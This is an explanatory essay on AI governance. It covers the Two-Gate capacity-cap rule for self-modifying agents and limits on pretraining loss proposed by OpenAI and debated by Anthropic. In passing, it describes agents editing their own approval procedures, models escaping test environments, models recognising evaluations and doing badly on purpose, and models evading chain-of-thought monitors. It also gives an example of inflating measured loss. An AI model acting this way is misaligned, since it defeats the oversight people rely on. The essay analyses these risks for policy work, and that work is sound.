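Wang and colleagues propose a practical rule, called Two-Gate, for keeping an agent within the boundary. The designer first fixes a family of predictors with a VC dimension of at most K(m), a cap that depends on the number of training examples m. The agent may accept a change only if its new hypothesis class lies within this family and the new predictor clearly beats the old one on separate validation examples:

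new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the most that validation error is likely to differ from true error for any predictor in the family, and τ is an extra margin. With n validation examples, ε is about √(K/n). Since both measured errors can be off by ε, a change that passes the test lowers the true error by at least τ.

Suppose K is 100 and there are a million validation examples. Ignoring constants, ε is 0.01. If τ is also 0.01, a new predictor has to beat the old one by 3 percentage points. If an agent starts with a true error of 30% and the best predictor in its family has an error of 10%, it can accept at most 20 changes.

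The capacity cap lets the agent reuse its validation examples. An agent that tests thousands of changes on the same examples will normally find some that do well by luck. The cap limits how much luck can inflate a result, because ε applies to every predictor in the family. But the designer has to choose the family and the thresholds without looking at the validation data.

Wang and colleagues also require either that the agent can't edit the approval procedure or that every permitted edit preserves the same cap. This condition is hard to meet with a capable system, because an agent that could break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, might also be able to change an approval procedure that runs on the same machines.

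Passing the gate doesn't guarantee a good design either. The 2025 version compared the agent's final predictor with the best one in the whole capped family. The current proof for architectural changes compares it only with the best one in the class where the agent ended up, so an agent could follow the rule and still get stuck with a mediocre architecture.

The 2025 version tested the Two-Gate rule on polynomials, but the current version contains no experiments. In the test, an agent could raise the degree of its polynomial step by step to 30. It had 150 training examples and 60 validation examples, with 35% of the labels flipped at random. Under Two-Gate, the agent stopped after a few changes with a test error of 0.350. An agent that accepted any increase in capacity that didn't worsen its training score ended with a test error of 0.409.

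The first experiment doesn't show that the capacity cap helped. The cap was 31, and if Wang and colleagues measured capacity as the degree plus one, it allowed every degree up to 30. The validation test would then account for the whole improvement. A second experiment kept the class fixed and varied only how long the agent trained. Stopping at a preset limit kept the gap between training and test loss small, while training for 50,000 steps left a larger one. Engineers have long stopped training early to limit this gap.

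Gao and colleagues provide better evidence for the validation half of the rule, using language-model agents with no capacity cap. When an agent kept every change that scored higher on a sample of validation tasks, 46% of the changes it kept made it worse. Gao and colleagues cut this share to under 3% with a statistical test that accepts a change only once enough evidence has accumulated and spreads a fixed allowance for mistakes over all the rounds. They also correct for reusing validation tasks, but they have to assume the size of the correction, whereas Two-Gate derives it from the capacity cap.

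### Turning a memory limit into a capacity limit

A regulator can't inspect an abstract family of predictors, but memory is measurable. Suppose M bits fully specify a predictor. The software that reads the bits is fixed, and everything else that affects the answers is in the bits themselves. Since M bits have 2^M possible settings, there are at most 2^M different predictors. Labeling d points in every possible way takes at least 2^d different predictors, so

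2^d ≤ 2^M, and therefore d ≤ M

A memory cap of M bits also caps capacity, because it limits the VC dimension to at most M. This bound applies to the whole reachable set, since every design the agent could adopt has to fit into the same M bits. A memory cap also settles how to account for numerical precision and mixtures of experts, because every stored bit counts toward it, whether or not the model uses that bit for a particular token.

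If each token counts as one example and each prediction as right or wrong, then ignoring constants, the bound for a model with 8-bit parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is as follows.

| Parameters | Memory | M in bits | √(M/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 100 gigabytes | 8 × 10^11 | 0.23 |
| 10^13 | 10 terabytes | 8 × 10^13 | 2.3 |

Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee is empty for the larger model, and it becomes empty at about 1.9 trillion parameters. Restoring the constants multiplies both results by about 0.6, which leaves the larger one above 1. Even 0.23 is a weak guarantee, since a model that got 5% of its training examples wrong might get 28% of new ones wrong.

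A memory cap protects the guarantee by restricting what the agent can learn. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the learner has to find a cutoff among the whole numbers and label every number at or above it as positive. This class has a VC dimension of 1, so a computer with enough memory can learn it easily. A machine with fixed memory can't always learn it, because some cutoffs are too large to store. Its error rates on training examples and new examples would be similar, but both could be high.

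### Why this would be hard to use as regulation

At the scale of current models, Two-Gate would block nearly everything. For the model with 10^11 parameters, the memory bound gives K = 8 × 10^11. Reducing ε to 0.01 would then take about 8 × 10^15 validation examples, more than 500 times the amount of training data. But about 18,000 examples that played no part in developing a model are enough to measure its error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever its size. A regulator who wanted to know whether a new model was really an improvement would do much better to keep a supply of secret test questions than to cap the model's capacity.

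The 2025 version suggests making the cap, K(m), proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, so a company with a hundred times as much data could have ten times the capacity. This is sensible for reliable learning, but awkward for a regulator trying to restrain the most powerful developers, because it allows the most capacity to the companies with the most data.

A more basic problem is that the theorem concerns generalization, meaning how well performance on known examples carries over to new ones. An agent whose skill at breaking into computers carried over reliably to new computers would satisfy it. Also, nobody can currently calculate how capable the best possible model under a given memory cap, such as 100 gigabytes, would be. The cap limits the number of predictors a developer can choose from, but the developer can find a better one among them by improving training,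 which is one reason capability per parameter keeps rising.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) tries to connect the theorem to safety. People can correct an agent's behavior in only a limited number of cases and have to hope that the corrections carry over to others. The paper argues that the corrections may stop carrying over if self-modification lets the agent's capacity grow without limit. The concern is reasonable, but the theorem shows only that a worst-case guarantee disappears, not that corrections would fail in the cases an agent actually meets.

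*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a gate that tests an endless series of proposed changes for safety, where safe and unsafe changes look partly alike. If the gate's probabilities of accepting an unsafe change add up to a finite total, its probabilities of accepting a safe one must too. A gate that keeps its total risk bounded would therefore eventually reject nearly every improvement.

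The assumption of independent examples also fits language models poorly, because neighboring tokens in a document depend heavily on each other. If a document of 1,000 tokens counts as one example, 15 trillion tokens make only 15 billion examples, and the result for the model with 10^11 parameters rises from 0.23 to 7.3. The guarantee would then be empty for any model above about 2 billion parameters. A research agent departs even further from the assumption, because its actions affect what it sees next. People may also change their behavior in response to a model. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that when a learner classifies people who can improve in response, a finite VC dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning.

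The best-known objection to this kind of bound comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in standard training sets with random ones and found that many neural networks could still fit them perfectly. These networks learned nothing useful from the random labels, but the same kinds of network generalize well when trained on real ones. Since the hypothesis class is the same in both cases, its VC dimension can't explain the difference.

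*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) adds that the VC dimension of a modern network is typically much larger than the number of training examples, so the VC bound on its error guarantees nothing. No bound that ignores both the data and the training algorithm can improve on it. The language model with 10^11 parameters is a partial exception if tokens count as independent examples, because it then has far more training data than most networks.

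Wang and colleagues reply in the 2025 version of their paper that a single oversized network may well generalize, but an agent that expands itself hundreds of times accumulates risk that no helpful tendency of the training process can offset. Their evidence is the polynomial experiment, which is far too small and too noisy to settle the question for language models. They also overstate their case when they say that without a capacity cap there is no learning guarantee at all. Only the distribution-free guarantee is lost, and researchers have developed others that take the data or the trained network into account. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets several of these newer bounds as measuring how much information it takes to describe what the network learned, rather than everything it could have learned. On this interpretation, a very large network can still have a useful guarantee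 if what it learned is simple.

Finally, no regulator could work out the reachable set of a real AI agent. Computing the exact VC dimension of even one neural network is intractable, although upper bounds are available. For a system with several parts, Wang and colleagues suggest tracking the number of parameters, the size of any database it searches, and the number of functions in its tool library. But a small change to one part can multiply the effect of a change to another, and they call finding a combined measure an open challenge. The memory argument fails if an agent can search the web, because its M bits no longer fully specify the predictor when outside information affects its answers.

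Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a practical version of this problem for coding agents. They argue that an agent with a frozen model might keep extending the range of improvements it can make by rewriting its scaffold, the software and tools around the model. For example, it could write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use that script in later rounds to check fixes it couldn't check before. Existing safety frameworks time their reassessments around training, so they could miss such a change. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say they can't measure the range of possible improvements directly. They propose an experiment that would keep the model fixed, add tools one at a time and count how many more tasks the agent could solve, but they have not run it.

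Wang and colleagues state much of this as the scope of their result. They assume independent examples from one fixed distribution, and they study how much data learning requires, not how much computation. They analyze the five kinds of self-modification separately, although a real agent would combine them. They also note that if the cap grows with the data, each sample size has its own guarantee, and no single guarantee covers them all. Within that scope, an engineer can use the theorem to identify which property a self-modifying system must have to keep a worst-case guarantee about learning, and can then fix the family of predictors in advance and protect the gate. A legislator would still need some other way to decide how large a model may be, or a measure of what the trained model has learned, such as its pretraining loss.

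## Limits set on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text, regardless of its size or the compute used to train it. AI companies have long used loss to track their own progress but rarely publish the numbers. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released his company's figures and proposed limits based on them. Anthropic responded with its own figures twelve days later.

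### Loss and perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss at that point is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, and it grows as p shrinks. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over the held-out text.

Suppose the text has only two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of ½ and the second a probability of ⅛:

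loss = (−ln ½ − ln ⅛) ÷ 2 = (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.39

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss:

perplexity = e^1.39 ≈ 4

On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of ½ would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Loss and perplexity can each be calculated from the other, so a limit on perplexity is also a limit on loss. OpenAI publishes its values as log-perplexity, which is another name for loss.

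A good predictor is also a good compressor. Software can store a text in less space by giving short codes to likely tokens. A token with a probability of ½ needs one bit, and a token with a probability of ⅛ needs three. The first model would therefore need four bits for the text, and the second model would need two. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of data. He argues that other AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

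### Why loss includes efficiency gains

Suppose a government limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP, and the best model a company can pretrain within that limit has a loss of 0.80. The company then finds a method that makes pretraining ten times as efficient. Within the same limit, it can now build a model that would previously have taken 10^26 FLOP, with a loss well below 0.80. If the government had instead set the limit at a loss of 0.80, the company would have to stop training at 10^24 FLOP.

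In the formula E = C × A(t), a compute ceiling restricts only C, the physical compute, while a loss limit restricts E, the effective compute, at least for pretraining. Nobody therefore has to estimate how fast algorithms improve or lower the limit every year to compensate. The limit applies equally whether a new method came from a researcher, an agent or files stolen from a competitor. It also covers better training data, which Patel and Han found had contributed more than better training recipes in their small experiments.

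Pachocki also makes this point, writing that perplexity could serve as a benchmark "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI systems made those advances, a compute threshold set in 2026 could become useless within months, while a loss limit would still work unchanged.

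Loss is also easier to plan around than most test scores. Kaplan notes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company can also measure it repeatedly during a run and stop before the model crosses the limit. Because loss is measured before release, the limit can cover a model the company never releases.

However, efficiency gains are still useful under a loss limit. After the tenfold improvement in the example, the company could train ten models at the limit with the compute that one used to require. It could also train a smaller model to the same loss and run more copies of it as AI researchers. Limiting the total research done by all the copies would require a cap on research compute, because the loss limit only restricts how good each pretrained model is.

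### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For GPT-3.5 and every later model on the published curve, OpenAI measured perplexity on a part of its internal code that it keeps out of training. Public text would make a worse test because copies spread across the internet, and a model may have memorized some of them.

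Pachocki links several values on the curve to new abilities. For example, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 brought the fluent conversation behind the first version of ChatGPT.

| Loss | Perplexity | Model or expected change |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
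| about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

The model with a loss of 0.76 gave the right token a probability of about 47% (the geometric mean over the text), compared with 37% for GPT-3.5. A small difference in average loss like this can reflect a large gain on the hard tokens, because many tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as closing brackets and names that appeared a line earlier. Predicting much of the rest depends on understanding what the program is supposed to do.

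Pachocki wants the leading developers to agree on standards for testing models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and for attacking the arguments that these models are safe, by the time anyone first uses them. He also wants companies to set a first common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. His example of a milestone for crossing it is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects these monitors and other current ways of auditing models to work less well as loss falls, and expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them. He hopes further limits will follow, each with its own milestone.

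He doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and adds that current tests may not look for them. The window is extrapolated from a few earlier models, and nobody has shown that danger begins there. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a point made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Scaling laws predict the loss, but someone still has to find out what a model with that loss can do. Legislators faced the same problem with compute and GPT-3's arithmetic, and a more accurate input to the prediction doesn't solve it.

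OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed it with an essay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they proposed that companies agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

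They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". That gives the proposal some credibility. But The Rupture Brief notes that the essay names no outside verifier and no government overseer. Each company would then compute its own loss on its own secret code and decide whether its monitoring had reached the milestone, and the company in the lead would have the most to gain from a lenient decision.

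### What changed in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published loss values, which cover 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit left out OpenAI's newest internal model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between about four and ten.

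The two rates have very different consequences for Pachocki's window. Starting from a loss of 0.76:

| Rate of fall | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.156 a year | about 5 months | about 6 months |

At the new rate, companies would have to agree on a limit and develop better monitors almost immediately, whereas the old rate would give them years.

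Before 2026 the curve is nearly flat. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on it, even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points to the later part of the curve as evidence that pretraining can still improve.

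A limit on loss would therefore have barely affected OpenAI during three years of rapid progress, then suddenly become hard to meet. Two broad measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, show no break in early 2026, though they should if loss by itself were a good measure of capability.

METR researchers offered a possible explanation on December 5, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. As Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes it, models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at greater length. Both indexes let models use as many output tokens as help, so using them better could raise scores while loss barely changed. On this account, OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly in how they used their output and the 2026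 models mainly in prediction, so overall progress could look steady even though its source changed. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and it fits the figures Kaplan published.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary reason for the break. OpenAI is widely believed to have struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described Spud, an OpenAI model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had been saving up and used its spare hardware for larger runs, loss would drop quickly without AI systems helping with the research. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

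Anthropic's loss provides a rough check, because it kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This suggests that part of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up, as gw argues, and part was more general. If much of it was catching up, the rate of 0.156 a year probably won't last, and companies have more time than the table implies.

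The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it held out little data. All the models were tested on the same data, so random sampling error should affect them similarly. A bias toward newer models would be harder to rule out. For example, if OpenAI's recent training data resembled its internal code more closely, loss on that code would fall faster than loss on text in general.

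Mowshowitz also points out that a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may distort the early part of the curve. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new one produces fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict and the loss per token goes up. If it needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, for example, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 in the old tokens, and the improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. OpenAI may have corrected for this. If it didn't, the curve before 2026 was less flat than it looks, but the steep fall afterwards would remain unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

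### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and in return published Anthropic's loss curve, from Claude 1 to the company's most capable internal system. But he argued that a limit on loss would not account for reinforcement learning, that developers could manipulate the number, and that the limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

To show how much a model's loss leaves out, Kaplan compared it with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The values below appear in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

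| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same as 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same as 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same as 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 |

OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning. They outscore GPT-4o by 15.5 and 22 points, with almost no difference in loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

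That comparison is a little unfair as a test of loss. GPT-4.5 did not go through the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o3, and would probably have outscored o3 if it had. Loss may still be a good guide to how capable a model could become with a given amount of later training. Kaplan takes a similar view, writing that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities "but not an upper bound". A model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but one with a higher loss may be more capable still. A limit needs an upper bound because it is meant to guarantee that a permitted model can't do more than a certain amount, and loss alone doesn't provide one.

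Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can manipulate the number through how they arrange training and format the test, oaoage reports. Zach Stein-Perlman, who favors caps on research compute, made a similar objection when Pachocki's post appeared. He thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the capabilities the developer cares about.

A crude example shows how little it might take. Suppose a developer multiplies every probability the model gives by 0.98 and assigns the remaining 2% to tokens that never occur. The loss rises by

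−ln 0.98 ≈ 0.02

That would hide about eleven months of progress at the pace before 2026, or about seven weeks at the pace since. The model still ranks the real tokens in the same order, so it can do the same work as before. An inspector with access to the model would spot this trick and could easily reverse it, but a developer could find subtler ones. For instance, the developer could save some of its best code for a later stage of training, so that the model does poorly on code when measured and learns it afterwards.

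On LessWrong, David Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. That seems right as long as developers want a low loss, since they can lower it only by making the model predict better or by letting the test text leak into its training. But under a limit, they would want the measured loss to be high, and any developer can make a model look worse than it is, on this metric or on capability tests.

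The third drawback is that companies that can't lower the loss any further can start from smaller pretrained models and do much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". The concern is reasonable, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior the scoring program rates highly, even when the work isn't good.

However, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing that models with lower base perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. Their chains of thought therefore show a monitor less of how they reached their answers. A weaker pretrained model with a lot of reinforcement learning should depend more on written reasoning for hard problems, giving the monitor more to read. On this view, a loss limit would restrain the ability that makes today's monitors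 unreliable, so Pachocki's pairing of loss limits with monitoring makes sense even if loss is a poor measure of overall capability.

Written reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model reached its decision. draganover also says that changes in architecture could increase what models do without written reasoning, and cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers repeatedly. draganover wants every leading company to publish the relationship between its models' perplexity and the length of task they can complete without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. A regulator could then limit that ability directly instead of using loss as a proxy.

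### The measures Kaplan wants instead

Kaplan supports sharing loss data but would not base a limit on it alone. Faisal proposes three further measures. Companies would score each model's overall capability after post-training, test whether it could get past the systems that monitor it, and track how much AI was speeding up their research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results for models that the public can't use. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete metric. Kaplan at least answers that complaint in his post.

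Each of these measures tracks the danger more closely than loss does. A capability score would have put o3 above GPT-4.5. A test of evasion addresses the reason for Pachocki's milestone, since companies need to know whether a model can get around its monitors before they rely on them. The third would pick up recursive self-improvement itself, even when no single model at the company looks exceptional.

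Capability scores and estimates of research acceleration are also harder to turn into a single limit than loss, which is precise, though incomplete. A capability score depends on which benchmarks go into it and how much effort the developer puts into getting good answers, and a model that recognizes an evaluation might deliberately do badly. The acceleration of research is even harder to measure. METR estimated a factor of about two for Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, a company near a limit of, say, 2.5 could plausibly argue that it was on either side.

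A limit based on several measures works best if crossing the threshold on any one of them triggers it. A company that shifted its effort to reinforcement learning would avoid the loss threshold but cross the capability threshold, and a company that held down its benchmark scores might still have a loss low enough to trigger the limit. If a model had to cross every threshold before the limit applied, a company could avoid the limit by staying within any one of them.

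### Different tokenizers and different code

Pachocki wants a metric that works across companies, but the published losses can't be compared directly. Manheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Splitting the same text into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower even if its models predict the text as a whole no better.

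Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of code, where a byte is roughly one character. The models predict the code equally well, each with a total loss of 200.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Total loss | 200 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would stop Company B and leave Company A well within the rules. Company A could also lower its risk of hitting the limit by switching to a tokenizer with longer tokens, without changing how well its model predicts text.

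The solution is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens ÷ number of bytes

Both companies then get 0.20. Defenders of OpenAI's post, including Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied to critics that an adjustment would not be difficult and that the post was not a specific proposal. Manheim accepts that Pachocki's wording leaves room for an adjustment, but he objects that a company making a good-faith effort to reach a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule has to change to be fair.

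Dividing by bytes is easy, but it gives a fair comparison only if both companies use the same text. Each now uses its own internal code, which may be more repetitive than the other's, and Kaplan says that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Neither company is likely to give its private code to a competitor, and a public text would soon end up in training data and make the loss look too low.

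An independent evaluator could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it. But the evaluator would need access to unreleased pretrained models, and would have to run them without letting the companies record the text. The evaluator's choice of text would also affect the results. A model that is good at code and mediocre at chemistry would look close to the limit if the collection were mostly code, and far from it if the collection were mostly chemistry. Including more code would probably give a better warning about automated AI research, while including more biology might reveal other dangers.

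AI-written text can also bias the measurement. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and a model is usually good at predicting text from models similar to itself. If the shared collection included a lot of recent code from Claude, Anthropic's models would have an unfairly low loss. The evaluator could commission new text from people, but that is expensive, and it is getting harder to be sure that none of them used AI.

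Even with a perfect shared text, companies couldn't calculate a common limit from Pachocki's numbers alone. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 applies to OpenAI's tokens and code, so the evaluator would have to measure OpenAI's older models on the shared text to find out which losses correspond to the abilities he describes. Anthropic's models might show the same abilities at a different loss, because Anthropic uses different training data and post-training.

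### Progress that accumulates behind the limit

A loss limit restricts the models a company may build but lets its research continue. Stein-Perlman's worry that better algorithms would accumulate during a slowdown applies especially to this kind of limit, because a company at the limit could not use those algorithms to build better pretrained models while the limit was in place. Under a compute ceiling, it could use each discovery to build a somewhat better model.

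Suppose a company stays at the limit for two years while its pretraining becomes ten times as efficient each year. When the limit lifts, the company can use its existing hardware to train with a hundred times as much effective compute as before. The gain might be smaller, because researchers held to the permitted loss could miss methods that help only in large runs. The jump could still be large, and it would come just as people were getting used to relying on a new kind of monitor.

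Pachocki's plan for successive limits would help with this. A company that met the first milestone could train only up to the second limit, however much efficiency it had accumulated. But the companies would have to agree on the second limit before lifting the first, and set the two close enough together that if the new monitors failed, they would fail on a model that was only slightly more capable.

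Stein-Perlman's deeper objection to the milestone is that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and he thinks people are unlikely to find a way soon. If he is right, a company that took the commitment seriously could be stuck at the first limit indefinitely, and a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to accept weak evidence. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring might pass every test its developers can devise and still miss the behavior it is meant to catch, particularly if the model detects that it is being tested.

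Although Manheim partly defends perplexity, he strongly agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient. Given how uncertain and serious the risk is, he thinks companies should first stop all training and resume only once they have agreed on the rules.

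## Updating the limits and slowing the use of new models in research

A limit on pretraining loss accounts for better algorithms automatically, while a limit on compute does so only if somebody keeps lowering it. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and a revision takes L years. By the time the new number takes effect, the old one is too high by a factor of

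g^L

If g is 10, Ho's best guess, the limit slips by a factor of about 3 during a six-month procedure and 100 during a two-year one. Some recent proposals don't require an estimate of g. The most prominent comes from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who wants companies to wait before using a new model in their research.

### How long a revision takes

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technological changes make it necessary, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the EU's legislators have given it. It first consults experts from the member states and normally invites public comments for four weeks. After adoption, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months. Including a few months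 for drafting, nine months would be quick for the whole process.

California takes longer. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to send the legislature recommendations on the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The legislature then has to pass a bill, and most California laws take effect the following January 1. A recommendation made in January 2027 would therefore normally change the law in January 2028, unless two thirds of the legislature voted to make the change effective immediately. If someone discovers a better training method just after an annual report, the law might not reflect it for two years.

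Writing a falling ceiling into a treaty could avoid these delays, but the drafters would have to predict how fast algorithms will improve. If the ceiling falls threefold a year and g is 10, then after three years the ceiling is (10/3)^3 ≈ 37 times too high. If it falls tenfold a year and g is 3, then after three years it is about 37 times too low and prohibits models the drafters did not intend to ban.

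| Way of updating | Delay | Too high by, if g is 3 | Too high by, if g is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | about 9 months | 2.3 times | 5.6 times |
| California, from recommendation to new law | 12 months | 3 times | 10 times |
| California, if the change comes just after a report | 24 months | 9 times | 100 times |
| Ceiling falling threefold a year, after three years | none | correct | 37 times |

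Estimates of g range from under 2 to about 60, so a schedule would still need a body that can correct it. The ceiling could keep falling unless that body voted to stop it, so anyone who wanted a looser limit would at least have to persuade the body to act.

These slippages are tolerable for the European threshold because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. They matter more in California, which has no such power, and they matter most for a ceiling.

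A limit can also depend on a model's test results rather than a compute figure that needs updating. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes an early version in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer that finds them pauses some of its research, and the other developers pause related work when they hear about it. They all resume once they have met certain safety thresholds.

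Tests also go out of date. METR found that the length of the tasks models can manage was doubling every four months. At that pace, if the hardest task in a new set is eight times as long as those models can manage today, models will be able to do it in a year. Skilled people then have to spend months writing harder tasks.

### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the company as a whole instead of individual models. The rules could apply to companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. These companies' duties would extend to how they protect their research secrets and how they use models they never release.

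A rule like this would cover Anthropic no matter how little compute it used to train its models. It would also account for research done by a model's predecessor, because running thousands of agents costs money. SB 53's revenue threshold only partly achieves this, because the law's duties still depend on a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Better algorithms don't weaken a spending threshold much at the frontier, because the leading companies have so far put their savings into more research. The threshold would miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply, as DeepSeek nearly did. It might also cover a company that spends billions on AI for advertising or warehouse robots, so a legislature would probably need some test of how the money is spent. Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea determines only which companies have duties and doesn't limit how fast those companies may go.

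### Thresholds for automated research

The leading developers have their own safety frameworks, which set out what to do when AI reaches certain thresholds of ability at AI research. The thresholds below for OpenAI come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and those for Google DeepMind come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company and level | Threshold |
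|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
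| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

At its High level, OpenAI calls for stronger security. At Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. At its own levels, Google DeepMind calls for better protection of the model's parameters, and for a written argument that the model is safe before the company uses it widely in-house.

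Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had already met its threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

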